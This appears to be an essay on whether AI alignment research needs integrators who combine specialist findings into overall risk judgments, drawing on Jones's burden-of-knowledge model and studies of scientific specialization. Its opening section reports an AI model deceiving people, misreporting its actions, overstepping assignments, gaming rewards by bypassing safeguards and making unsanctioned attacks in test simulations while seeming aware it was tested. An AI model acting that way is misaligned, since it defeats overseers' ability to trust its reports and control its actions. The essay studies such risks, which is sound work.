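# Specialization and the judgment of overall risk in AI alignment research

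## Alignment research and the question of who judges the overall risk

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably do what people intend, and on finding out whether they do. Both are hard because nobody writes the behaviour of a modern AI model line by line. A developer trains the model with software that adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on examples and tests. The developer then has to study the trained model to learn what it will do, and a model that scores well can still behave badly in a situation that no test covered. Alignment researchers come from fields including machine learning (the study of programs that learn from data), computer security, economics and philosophy.

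Companies and governments want this research to inform their decisions. One such decision comes round with every new model: whether to release it.

### One release decision

In September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was planning to launch its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reported that the model would have gone into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex and carried out more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI then cancelled the launch, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, attributed the decision to weak results in alignment testing. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the new model deceived people more readily than its predecessors and was more inclined to overstep its assignment to get a task done. *OpenAI won't release next Astra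 model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the deception included failing to tell people about actions the model had or had not taken.

Suppose the choice were still open, and OpenAI had asked one specialist from each of the four fields for advice.

The machine learning researcher would want to know how often the model oversteps, why, and whether more training would fix it. A likely cause is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more capable models get better at gaming those rewards, including by bypassing safeguards when cheating raises the score. Jain, however, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. OpenAI said it would keep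 building later versions from the same base model, which makes sense only if further training can remove the fault. The researcher would also worry about the tests themselves. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the already released GPT-6 Astra through simulations, the model made a range of unsanctioned attacks. Jackson notes that it also often appeared aware that it was in a simulation, which makes it harder to infer what it would do outside one.

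A security specialist starts by considering an opponent. The opponent may be a criminal who uses the model, a thief who copies its weights, or the model itself, if it works against the people overseeing it. How often something goes wrong in ordinary use matters less to this specialist, since an attacker can choose when to act. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A successor would presumably be at least as capable. Even within security, people disagree about which opponent to put first. Most commentary on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic with similar hacking skills, focused on misuse by people. In *What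 Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that policymakers should look at the same model as a problem of losing control of AI.

These two specialists could keep misunderstanding each other because they may disagree about what sort of problem alignment is. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of a talk that Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute gave in October 2025, Lau and Irving describe two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a defence has to hold in the worst case and a single weakness can be fatal. In "Basinland", alignment is still hard, but it is a search problem. If training starts near a good region of behaviour, automated methods can move the model the rest of the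 way, and several partial solutions can be enough together. Lau and Irving hold that nobody yet knows which picture is closer to the truth. A modest rise in deception scores looks alarming in Adversaria, but in Basinland it looks more like an engineering defect to be fixed in the next version.

An economist would mainly add an account of how others will react. Some users responded to OpenAI's announcement by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson argues that companies trailing in the race have huge incentives to push past safety concerns while a leader waits. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The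 economist would also point out that a developer collects the revenue from a release while strangers may bear much of the damage. More basically, economists have long studied how to delegate work to an agent whose aims differ from one's own and whom one cannot watch all the time. This is close to a description of the alignment problem, with an AI system as the agent.

Finally, the philosopher would start with the word "intend". Lau and Irving list details hidden in the usual definition of alignment: which humans, on what topics, and what it means to want something. These details have practical consequences. Alignment covers both how well a model follows its user's instructions and how well it keeps to human values, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and the two conflict when a user makes a harmful request. Human values also conflict with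 one another, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In the release decision, the philosopher's main question would be how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Measurement can't settle that question. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that risk can never fall to precisely zero, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

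### The question left over

Even if OpenAI had all four answers, it would still have to judge how dangerous it would be overall to release this model, in this form, now, compared with its other options.

None of the four specialists can judge the overall risk alone, because each needs information from the others. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, sometimes exceeds its assignment and reports badly on what it did. The first fault is only a nuisance if the model reports its actions and somebody can undo them, and the second does limited harm if the model stays within bounds. Jackson calls the pair "a potentially dangerous combination". How dangerous it is depends on whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch an action that the model leaves out of its report, which is a question for the security specialist. How often that could happen depends on how many people use the model and for what, which the economist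 might estimate. The philosopher can help judge whether the resulting risk is tolerable, but needs the other estimates first.

Judging overall risk also means comparing several courses of action, each with a different mix of dangers, because release is seldom a yes-or-no decision. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra to the public but reserve its full hacking abilities for a limited group of testers. A model also poses risks before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out different safeguards for different stages: containment in sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after public release. An Anthropic spokesperson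 likewise told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." And if OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, customers will keep using GPT-6 Astra, which has faults of its own.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes how the company judged the model's overall risk. Subject-matter experts wrote up their findings on each kind of threat, such as biological weapons or a misaligned model, and colleagues commented. One official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then made the "ultimate determination" of how the new model changed the analysis in the company's latest risk report (a developer's published assessment of the risks its AI systems pose). The conclusion was that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic acknowledged that this involved judgment calls, because the model was too capable for many of the objectively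 scored tests to be informative, which left noisy trends and the impressions of staff who had used it. The decision about release was partly separate from the formal assessment, since Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive security work and said that its formal risk policy had not required this restriction.

### Terms

*Specialization* is the narrowing of the range of knowledge an individual researcher masters. A company can employ experts on a hundred subjects while each of them knows less and less about the other ninety-nine.

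*Breadth* is how many distant topics a person, paper or team covers, and *depth* is how much prior work they have in one topic. The two compete for a person's time, but someone who spends ten years on cryptography and then five on economics has a good deal of both. Breadth depends on how distant the topics are, so someone who has worked on three ways of testing chatbots for deception has less breadth than someone who has worked on one of them and on insurance pricing.

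An *overall risk judgment* is a single reasoned verdict on how dangerous a system or course of action is, taking all relevant fields together. A set of separate expert reports does not qualify, however good each one is. The verdict can be very uncertain and need not be a number. "Low, with substantial uncertainty, and higher than last year" would qualify if the reasons given for it covered how the separate dangers affect one another.

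*Integrative judgment* is the ability to weigh findings from several fields, see how they depend on each other, and judge the overall risk. An *integrator* is a person or body, such as a committee, whose task is to exercise this judgment. The definition leaves open whether a machine could do the same work.

Integrative judgment is different from general knowledge, though the two are easily confused. A well-read person may be able to explain reinforcement learning, software exploits, the economics of delegation and the ethics of imposing risk clearly and correctly, yet have no idea how far a rise in unreported actions should lower confidence in a monitoring system. Integrative judgment includes knowing which finding would change the verdict if it were wrong, and which expert to question about it. This surely requires some general knowledge. How much depth it also requires is harder to say,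 and people who agree on everything else here can disagree about it.

Managing the teams is also different from judging the overall risk. A manager can make sure every team delivers its findings on time, settle disputes over staff and computing power, and hold the authority to say yes or no, all without weighing the findings against each other. A manager who releases a model whenever all the teams have signed off may apply that rule well without forming any view of the total danger. Arguments about who should decide are often only about authority. Jackson, for instance, thinks OpenAI was probably right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra and wrong to be the one deciding, and wants a framework in which governments assess models before release. There is a strong case for that based on incentives. But moving the decision to a government office changes who has the authority, and the office would still need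 someone able to judge the overall risk.

Interdisciplinary co-authorship gives a paper breadth, even if no single author has it. A security researcher and an economist can each write their half, agree on an introduction, and never have to ask what one half implies for the other. Some collaborations go much further, and a good one may be the best place to learn integrative judgment. The number of departments on a paper and the range of journals it cites measure breadth, but they show little about whether anyone combined the parts into an overall judgment.

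### The argument in five steps

The case for training and employing integrators has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Growing knowledge narrows experts.** The more a field knows, the more a newcomer must learn before reaching its frontier, and (in the theory of the economist Benjamin Jones) newcomers respond by mastering a smaller part of it. Evidence that researchers today command as wide a range as their predecessors did, in fields that have grown a great deal, would refute this.

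2. **This applies to alignment research.** The field has divided into branches, from the study of models' inner workings to the design of policy, and the premise is that its researchers are narrowing in the same way. It would be false if most of them still moved easily between distant branches, or if a newcomer could still learn the whole field in a year or two.

3. **Specialist findings do not add up to an overall risk judgment by themselves.** A fixed procedure, such as a formula or a set of thresholds, would refute this if it took the specialists' separate findings and produced verdicts as good as those of someone who had weighed them together.

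4. **Existing teams, institutions and tools do not reliably supply such a judgment.** A record of sound overall judgments from expert panels, company risk reports, outside reviewers or AI systems, sustained over many decisions, would refute this.

5. **Therefore integrators must be produced on purpose**, through training, hiring and rewards aimed at that ability.

The premise about alignment research is open to question. Lau and Irving estimate that the field has so far received a few thousand person-years of effort, most of it on a handful of approaches. One person might still be able to understand a field that small. But a judgment about releasing a model also draws on all of security and economics, which are large fields.

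The claim about existing institutions also raises the question of how anyone would recognise a sound judgment. If an official concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low and no catastrophe follows, the official may have judged well or been lucky. Telling these apart from outcomes alone would require many such cases, some of which could end in catastrophe. In practice the evidence has to be indirect: whether the judgment took account of how the dangers interact, whether informed outsiders reached the same one, and how well the same people or methods did on questions that were resolved sooner.

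The premises about narrowing also matter less to the argument than their place at the top of the list suggests. They explain why integrators might be scarce and why the shortage might get worse. But even if researchers are as broad as ever, overall judgments could still be missing because nobody has the job of making them. The remedy would then be to create the job, with no need for new training. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claims that findings do not combine into an overall judgment by themselves and that nothing already in place combines them.

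Even together, the four premises do not establish the conclusion, because they leave two questions open. The first is whether deliberate effort can produce integrators. Integrative judgment might be a talent that training barely improves, or one that employers cannot recognise. The second is whether decisions need an overall risk judgment. A company could instead follow a simple rule, such as never releasing a model that is more deceptive than its predecessor. Jain's stated reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra would fit such a rule quite well. The rule is less useful for deciding whether to release a model that is more honest than its predecessor but better at breaking into computers.

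## The burden of knowledge: why experts narrow and teams grow

The premise that growing knowledge narrows experts rests largely on an economic model of inventors. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) starts from the observations that nobody is born at the frontier of a field and that the frontier moves. Newcomers therefore have more and more to learn, and this is the burden of knowledge. They can respond by studying for longer, and also by specializing more narrowly and relying on colleagues for the rest. The model predicts how much they will do of each, and Jones tested its predictions against about two million US patents.

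### The circle of knowledge

Jones arranges all knowledge around a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch might be electronics, another biochemistry, another economics. At every point, a person must learn the same amount, called the depth D, to reach the frontier.

Each person chooses a career once, at the start of life. Production workers need no education and earn a wage. Innovators pick a position on the circle and a distance b to the right of it, and learn everything along that stretch. The distance b is their breadth, so someone with b = 1/4 has mastered a quarter of all there is to know. (No real inventor comes close, but simple fractions keep the arithmetic readable.) The amount learned is b times D, and the cost of learning it is

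E = (bD)^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) describes how steeply the effort of learning rises with the amount learned. Learning twice as much takes twice the effort if ε is 1, and about 2.8 times the effort if ε is 1.5.

Once educated, innovators have ideas at random moments. Each idea needs expertise covering some length k of the circle, measured from the innovator's own position. An innovator whose breadth b is at least k can carry out the idea alone. A narrower one needs a team of k/b people, rounded up. An idea with k = 0.6 takes one person if b = 3/4, but three people if b = 1/4.

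Jones assumes that someone who can draw on more facts, theories and methods will invent more, so breadth raises earnings. Breadth also costs more, so innovators broaden their knowledge until a little more would cost as much as it earned. They spread themselves evenly around the circle, since people working at the same spot tend to duplicate each other's inventions.

### When breadth shrinks

In the model, innovators spend a fixed share of their lifetime income on education. If incomes grow at a rate g each year, so does education spending. The cost of education is the amount learned raised to the power ε, so the amount learned grows at only g/ε.

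Meanwhile the depth of knowledge is changing. Jones ties it to the productivity of the economy, X, with a second exponent, δ (delta): D = X^δ. When productivity rises by 1%, depth rises by about δ%, so depth grows at δg a year. Breadth is the amount learned divided by depth, and its growth rate is therefore the difference between the two:

growth rate of b = g/ε − δg = −(δ − 1/ε)g

Experts narrow if and only if knowledge deepens faster than each generation's extra education can keep up with (δ > 1/ε). If knowledge grows slowly, or if extra learning takes little time, people can become broader even as their fields deepen.

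Longer training is, on its own, poor evidence that the burden of knowledge is rising. As an economy grows larger and richer, inventions become more valuable and more education becomes worth paying for, so education would increase even if the frontier of knowledge did not advance.

In the model, people working at the same time all get the same amount of education, however deep their field, but those in deeper fields specialize more narrowly. If a field demanded more training for the same reward, fewer people would enter it, and the reduced competition would raise rewards there until they evened out across fields.

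### A worked example

Suppose δ = 1, ε = 1.5 and productivity grows by 2% a year. Then δ exceeds 1/ε by one third, so breadth shrinks by a third of 2%, or about 0.67% a year. At that rate, breadth halves in 104 years.

To calculate team sizes, suppose also that k is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that b = 1/n for some whole number n. An idea is then equally likely to need any number of people from 1 to n, and the average team has (n + 1)/2 members. The table starts from b = 1/2 and gives depth, spending and learning as multiples of their starting levels.

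| Years elapsed | Depth of knowledge | Education spending | Amount each innovator learns | Breadth | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 104 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| 208 | 64 | 64 | 16 | 1/8 | 4.5 |

After a century, innovators know four times as much as their predecessors did, but their knowledge covers only half as large a share of what there is to know.

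This narrowing slows the economy. On a steady growth path, the model gives

g = p(1 − σ) / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

where p is the growth rate of the population. The other new symbols describe what makes inventors productive. σ (sigma) is the loss from duplicated work. χ (chi) is the effect of existing technology on the next invention, positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier and negative if the easy ones have gone. β (beta) is how much breadth adds to an inventor's output. The burden of knowledge enters through the last term of the denominator, which multiplies the pace of narrowing by the damage that narrowing does.

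With p = 1%, σ = 0.2, χ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the formula gives 2% growth, as in the example. If breadth held steady, the last term would be zero and growth would be 4%. These values are illustrative, but the mechanism offers one explanation for why productivity growth did not speed up during the twentieth century, even though the number of researchers rose enormously.

### The patent evidence

Jones used a database of US patents granted between 1963 and 1999. It lists the inventors from 1975 onwards, so Jones could follow individuals from one patent to the next.

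Team size was the easiest to measure. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.70 in 1975 to 2.25 at the end of the period. Among patents from inventors based in the United States, team size grew 17% per decade, and it grew in all 36 technology categories. In the worked example, teams grow only about 5% per decade in the first century. Either real inventors have narrowed much faster than those in the example, or teams have also grown for other reasons.

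Specialization is hard to measure because nobody records what an inventor knows. Jones instead measured how often consecutive patents by a solo inventor fell into different classes, out of the patent office's 414. A narrow expert should find it harder to switch classes. The test leaves out teams because a team member can enter a new field by relying on a partner's knowledge. It also includes only patents filed within three years of each other. People are more likely to switch over longer gaps, and the last years of the data would be missing those gaps, which would make switching appear to fall. Across the remaining 216,000 or so pairs of patents, the chance of a switch averaged 54% and fell by roughly a third of a percentage point a year between 1975 and 1993. This is a relative decline of 6% per decade, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialization.

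That reading is reasonable, but the switching rate doesn't measure breadth directly, so its 6% should not be compared with the shrinking b in the example. There may also be a selection effect. If inventors with wide-ranging projects increasingly took on partners, those still working alone would look narrower even if no individual had changed.

The third trend, a rise of about 0.6 years per decade in the age at which people first patent, has the weakest data. Patents do not list birth dates, so Jones ran inventors' names and zip codes through a website called AnyBirthday.com and found matches for 56,281 people, about 7.5% of US inventors. The patent office had published zip codes only for inventors who had not yet assigned their rights to an employer or anyone else, so the sample leans towards people who had at some point worked independently. The trend comes from 6,541 inventors who first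 appeared in the data in 1985 or later, when they were between 25 and 35. Controlling for technology, ownership and team size barely changed it. Still, the rise amounts to less than one year between 1985 and 1999, and people who first patented after 35 showed no such trend.

The final version, Jones (2009), appeared under the same title in the *Review of Economic Studies* and reports the same three upward trends. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, restates the published figures, including an increase in age at first patent of 6.57 years per century, based on the same 6,541 people. Fifteen years of data are too few to support a claim about a whole century. The 2005 version began with the model and used the patents to test its six predictions, whereas the 2009 abstract presents six facts and then a model showing how they could arise together. The later claim is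 more modest and fairer, since other models might produce the same facts.

A reader commenting on Klein's *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (2009), a blog post that reprints the abstract, pointed out that the sample stops just as the internet was becoming widely available. Patents from before 2000 can't show whether easier searching and communication have changed the pattern since.

The comparison between fields also fits the model. Drug patents averaged 2.90 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Jones estimated the depth of knowledge behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back. Patents with deeper knowledge behind them had larger teams, and solo inventors who held them were less likely to switch fields. The average age at first patent was close to 29 in almost every field, as the model predicted. But some of that uniformity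 comes from the method, because the comparison includes only people who first patented between ages 23 and 33, which limits how much the averages could differ.

The best argument for a rising burden of knowledge is that inventors were starting older even as they specialized more narrowly. If they had been narrowing for some unrelated reason while the frontier stood still, they would have had less to learn and could have started younger. The argument is good, but it relies on the age data.

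The main rival explanation is that research institutions have decayed. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an online essay, argues that academic funders and reviewers favour ageing insiders, reward cautious, labour-intensive work, and keep adding hurdles for newcomers. These practices could produce older, narrower researchers in larger teams without any change in the burden of knowledge. They may well explain part of the trends in universities. They explain the patents less well, because about 80% belong to corporations, and all three trends appear under corporate ownership as well as elsewhere.

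### When new theories replace old ones

The same essay's more basic objection is that knowledge does not always accumulate, because a new theory can make an old one unnecessary. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and explained the wandering paths of the planets with loops upon loops, and an astronomer might need a lifetime to learn the system well enough to improve it. Copernicus's model, which put the Sun at the centre, predicted less accurately at first, but improving it meant changing circular orbits into ellipses, which did not require the old loops. The essay argues that the moves from alchemy to chemistry and from Newton to Einstein were similar breaks.

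Jones allows for this possibility, noting that new ideas might replace or simplify old ones, so that depth falls as productivity rises. The model does not require δ to be positive. With δ = −0.5 and the other numbers from the example, breadth would double in about 30 years. The objection can succeed even if depth keeps rising, as long as enough old knowledge drops away to keep δ below the threshold of two thirds. If δ were 0.5, for example, knowledge would deepen by 1% a year, but experts would still slowly broaden.

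Jones reports that during the quantum revolution, usually dated from 1900 to 1927, future Nobel laureates in physics finished their doctorates and did their prize-winning work at increasingly young ages. Both ages were lowest in the late 1920s and then rose again, while in other fields they rose throughout. Replacing old knowledge can therefore lighten the burden, but in physics the relief was temporary.

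It is also rarer than *Against the Burden of Knowledge* suggests for a new theory to spare students from learning the old one. A commenter on the essay replied that students still learn Newton's mechanics, which remain an excellent approximation in ordinary conditions, and that whoever develops a new theory has to master the old one too, if only to explain why the new one is better. Copernicus had to know Ptolemy, and only later astronomers could skip him. Organising existing knowledge so that it takes less time to learn is a milder form of relief, but may be more common. Mendeleev's periodic table let chemistry students infer an element's properties from its position instead of memorising a long list of experiments.

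Tools can also reduce how much a person needs to learn. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without knowing how to make a processor, and a biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. Both benefit from other people's expertise without acquiring it, and AI may extend this a long way. This works best when the user can rely on the tool without examining how it works, but somebody judging the risk of an AI model has to examine how the tests and monitoring systems built by other specialists work.

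Whether the burden of knowledge rises therefore depends on the field and period. The evidence suggests that it rose for US inventors in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Alignment research is young and its methods change quickly, so the replacement of old knowledge by new could matter more there than in pharmaceuticals.

### Teams that form without effort

The model's treatment of ideas too broad for one person matters most for the question of integrators. Jones assumes that forming a team costs nothing and that the team can carry out the idea immediately. The innovator knows how broad a range of knowledge the idea needs, finds the people who cover it, and gets their full cooperation. The project succeeds as long as the members' expertise adds up to k.

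This is a sensible simplification in a paper about education and growth, but it leaves out the work of integrating what specialists find. In the model, assembling the four specialists for OpenAI's release decision would be enough. Nobody would have to work out what the security findings imply for the economist's estimate, or notice that the group lacks a fifth kind of expert. The model can support the claim that experts narrow, but it can't help us decide whether their findings combine by themselves, because it assumes that they do.

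The paper's opening example shows how much the assumption leaves out. Ted Hoff conceived the microprocessor and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, and the project fell behind. According to the history Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who could take the next step. In the model there would have been no delay, because Faggin would have joined as soon as Hoff had the idea.

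Jones suggests in a footnote that broader innovators may choose better projects because they are better at judging how feasible and important their ideas are. He adds that if teams were costly to assemble, narrow innovators would abandon more of their broad ideas. Both effects would make breadth more valuable than the basic model implies, and the first is close to integrative judgment. The equations don't represent either effect separately, because a single number, β, stands for everything that breadth contributes.

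By 2010 Jones was paying more attention to the difficulty of finding the right people. Jones found that inventors in teams switched fields about as often as before, while solo inventors switched less, so teamwork seemed to make up for individual narrowness. But in the same paper Jones warned that people evaluating a new idea may not know what expertise they need, and so may struggle to find suitable experts. This could create demand for generalists, with shallower knowledge and wider networks, who might also help specialists from distant fields understand each other. Jones thought the need for generalists was probably growing and said that their role in teams had yet to be studied.

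The model also gives nobody a reason to become someone who can connect several fields. The innovator who has the idea keeps all the income from it, and teammates get none. That is harmless if helping takes no effort, but few people will spend years learning how fields fit together in order to help for free. Innovators in the model also learn only one continuous stretch of the circle, at the start of life. A cryptographer therefore can't take up economics at 35, although that is one of the more likely ways to get a person who can connect the two fields.

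The basic model assumes that people with narrower expertise have ideas as broad as anyone else's and need more help with them. In an extension in the appendix, Jones considers what happens if their ideas are narrower too, and finds that teams grow only if the breadth of ideas shrinks more slowly than the breadth of expertise. If both shrink at the same pace, teams stay the same size. Researchers would then be narrowing without any change in team size, and ideas that crossed several fields would be missing because nobody had thought of them.

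## Whether researchers have in fact become narrower

Growing teams are the most visible sign of specialization, but an unreliable one. Team size, the range of topics a paper covers, the range of work it cites, and the range of topics one researcher publishes on can all change independently. For example, a paper on one small problem may cite work from five fields, and one person may write ten narrow papers, each on a very different subject.

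### Larger teams

Research teams grew in almost every field over the later twentieth century. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, cite a count by Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) in which average team size rose in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 fields of social science, and 24 of 27 fields in the arts and humanities. Even in mathematics, where researchers have no laboratory to share, the proportion of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%.

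Shared equipment such as particle accelerators may explain why physicists work together, but it can't explain a trend that also includes economists. Cheaper communication, changing customs about who counts as an author, and the wish to spread the risk of failed projects remain possible explanations, and Agrawal and colleagues list all three as rivals to the burden of knowledge. Team size may also affect what kind of work gets done. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and other products and concluded that large teams tend to develop existing ideas, while small ones more often overturn them.

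### Papers, cited work and careers since 2010

In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) measured all four things in one study. They drew 500 articles at random for every year from 2010 to 2025 in each of six fields: arts and humanities, computer science, engineering, medicine, physics and astronomy, and social sciences. Removing retracted papers and stray records left 47,959 articles.

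Their source, the open catalogue OpenAlex, labels each article with up to three topics and groups the topics into subfields and fields. Nee and colleagues set the distance d between two different topics at 1/3 if they share a subfield, 2/3 if they share only a field, and 1 if they share neither. The breadth of a paper is then

B = Σ pᵢ pⱼ d(i, j)

where pᵢ is topic i's share of the paper and the sum runs over every ordered pair of topics. A paper split equally between three topics scores 2/9 if all three belong to one subfield, and 2/3 if they come from three different fields. The same distances gave scores for the works that a paper cites and for a researcher's publications over the previous five years.

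| What they measured | Sample | Change, 2010–2022 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 38,285 articles | +37.3% | +34.4% to +40.3% |
| Breadth of a paper's topics | 29,992 articles with exactly three topics | −0.014 | −0.020 to −0.009 |
| Breadth of the work a paper cites | 2,619 articles | +0.027 | 0.000 to +0.055 |
| Breadth of one researcher (2019–2022 against 2010–2014) | 1,292 researchers | +0.019 | −0.008 to +0.046 |

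The 37.3% comes from a fitted trend, but the raw averages rose steeply too. Engineering papers had 2.34 authors on average in 2010–2014 and 4.00 in 2023–2025.

Papers narrowed only slightly. The fall of 0.014 is equivalent to replacing a topic from another field with one from the paper's own field in about one paper in ten. Papers in computer science, the field closest to most alignment research, stayed about as broad as before, and those in arts and humanities broadened a little. When Nee and colleagues treated the six fields as six observations, they could no longer distinguish the average decline from zero. Still, larger teams did not produce broader papers, and most of the extra authors seem to have worked on the same problem as their coauthors.

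The evidence that researchers cite a wider range of work is also tentative, because the increase is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among papers from the same field and year. Researchers probably draw on at least as wide a literature as they did in 2010 but write about a slightly narrower range of topics.

The result for individual researchers is the most relevant to specialization, but it comes from the smallest sample. Nee and colleagues picked one author at random from each of a subset of articles, which gave them 1,754 people. Only 1,316 had sufficiently long and reliable records, and 1,292 entered the comparison over time. Their breadth barely changed on average, though the interval is consistent with slight narrowing or moderate broadening. Depth, meaning how much recent work a person had done in the paper's own subfield, showed no clear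 change either.

A steady result would not prove that researchers know as wide a range of subjects as before, because the measure counts every paper with a researcher's name on it. A statistician who analyzes the data for a cancer study and then for a climate study gets credit for both subjects, but may not be able to judge a claim in either. As teams grow, more researchers will get credit this way, so publication lists could stay as wide as before while the range each person has mastered shrinks.

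Widespread access to generative AI after 2022 made little visible difference to breadth. Nee and colleagues extended each field's earlier trend in paper breadth to 2023–2025 and compared the forecasts with what happened. Four fields fell below the forecast, two rose above it, and the average gap was not statistically significant. Across 83 subfields, those closest to AI before 2019 did not clearly change more than the rest. Individual researchers looked broader in 2023–2025, by 0.033, but the increase shrank by about half and lost significance when the calculation used only each person's last ten papers, so part of it may reflect people publishing more. These results are early, because many papers from 2025 report work that began a year or two before.

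### A longer decline in generalists

Risha, Lin and colleagues, in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, found a large shift toward specialization over a longer period. They sorted research articles published between 1960 and 2020 into 292 fields, such as organic chemistry and discrete mathematics. For each of 2.3 million scientists, they then calculated the share of first-author papers in the person's most frequent field. They classified scientists with a share of at least one half as specialists and the rest as generalists. Generalists fell from about 55% of scientists in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s.

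In another version of the paper, which covers 2.78 million scientists, Risha and colleagues report a fall from 49% to 36%. The level depends on who is in the sample, but both versions show a decline. The measure makes people with short publication records look specialized. Someone with three papers, for example, counts as a generalist only if no two of them share a field. If the more recent scientists had published less by the time the data ended, the decline would look steeper than it was.

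Among scientists with at least ten papers, 82% stayed on the same side of the dividing line throughout. Risha and colleagues conclude that range is a fairly stable personal trait. If so, the decline happened mainly because newcomers started out narrower than the people they replaced.

This decline is compatible with the nearly flat result for 2010–2022. A fall of 15 percentage points in five decades is about 3 points per decade, or 2.5 points between the two periods that Nee and colleagues compared. If generalists score 0.3 higher than specialists on their scale (an illustrative figure), a shift of that size would lower the average by less than 0.01, which is around the bottom of their interval. A sample of 1,300 people is too small to detect such a slow change. The two measures also treat teamwork differently. Risha and colleagues counted only papers on which the scientist was first author,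 usually the person who did most of the work. Their measure would leave out the statistician's contributions to the cancer and climate studies, and so give a better idea of what the statistician has mastered.

The same study compared all-generalist teams with interdisciplinary teams of specialists on a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work but not the earlier work it built on. After adjustment for team size, year and career age, generalist teams had 31% higher odds of producing a paper in the top 5% for disruption. As the number of fields in a specialist team rose from three to ten, its chance of producing such a paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3%, while the chance for generalist teams stayed about the same. (In the version with the larger sample, it fell for both kinds of team.) This is some evidence that combining knowledge in one person has different effects from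 dividing it among several. But people who become generalists may differ from specialists in other ways, such as confidence or freedom to choose their projects. Risha and colleagues also left out teams that mixed the two types, to keep the comparison simple, and a company with one integrator and many specialists would be a mixed team.

### The opening of Soviet mathematics

Long-run trends cannot show that growing knowledge caused the narrowing, because too much else changed over the same decades. The best causal evidence comes from the opening of Soviet mathematics around 1990. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but until then their government had restricted their travel, their foreign publications and their contact with outsiders. When those barriers came down, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had far more to learn, especially in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians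 were strongest.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields where Soviet work had been strongest (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the three where it had been weakest. They used papers from 1970 to 2010 and excluded any with a Soviet author. The comparison should cancel out anything that affected all mathematicians alike, such as email. Average team size rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the Soviet-strong subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the other three. After adjustment, teams in the Soviet-strong subfields grew about 8% more. The gap was stable for two decades and began to widen only after 1990.

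Researchers in those subfields also became more specialized. The number of detailed topics a typical author had published on in the previous five years fell by 7% relative to the other subfields. For the same author over time, the relative fall was only 1%. But researchers five years into their careers covered 6% fewer topics than their predecessors had at that stage. So most of the narrowing came from newcomers, which fits Jones's assumption that people choose their range at the start of their careers.

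The main rival explanation is competition for jobs. Borjas and Doran found that after many Soviet mathematicians emigrated, American mathematicians whose research overlapped with theirs became less productive and more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing. Mathematicians under that pressure might team up to spread their risks. To test this, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals from Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. Teams there also grew disproportionately in the same subfields, so competition is unlikely to be the full explanation, although Agrawal and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), again reports faster team growth in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest.

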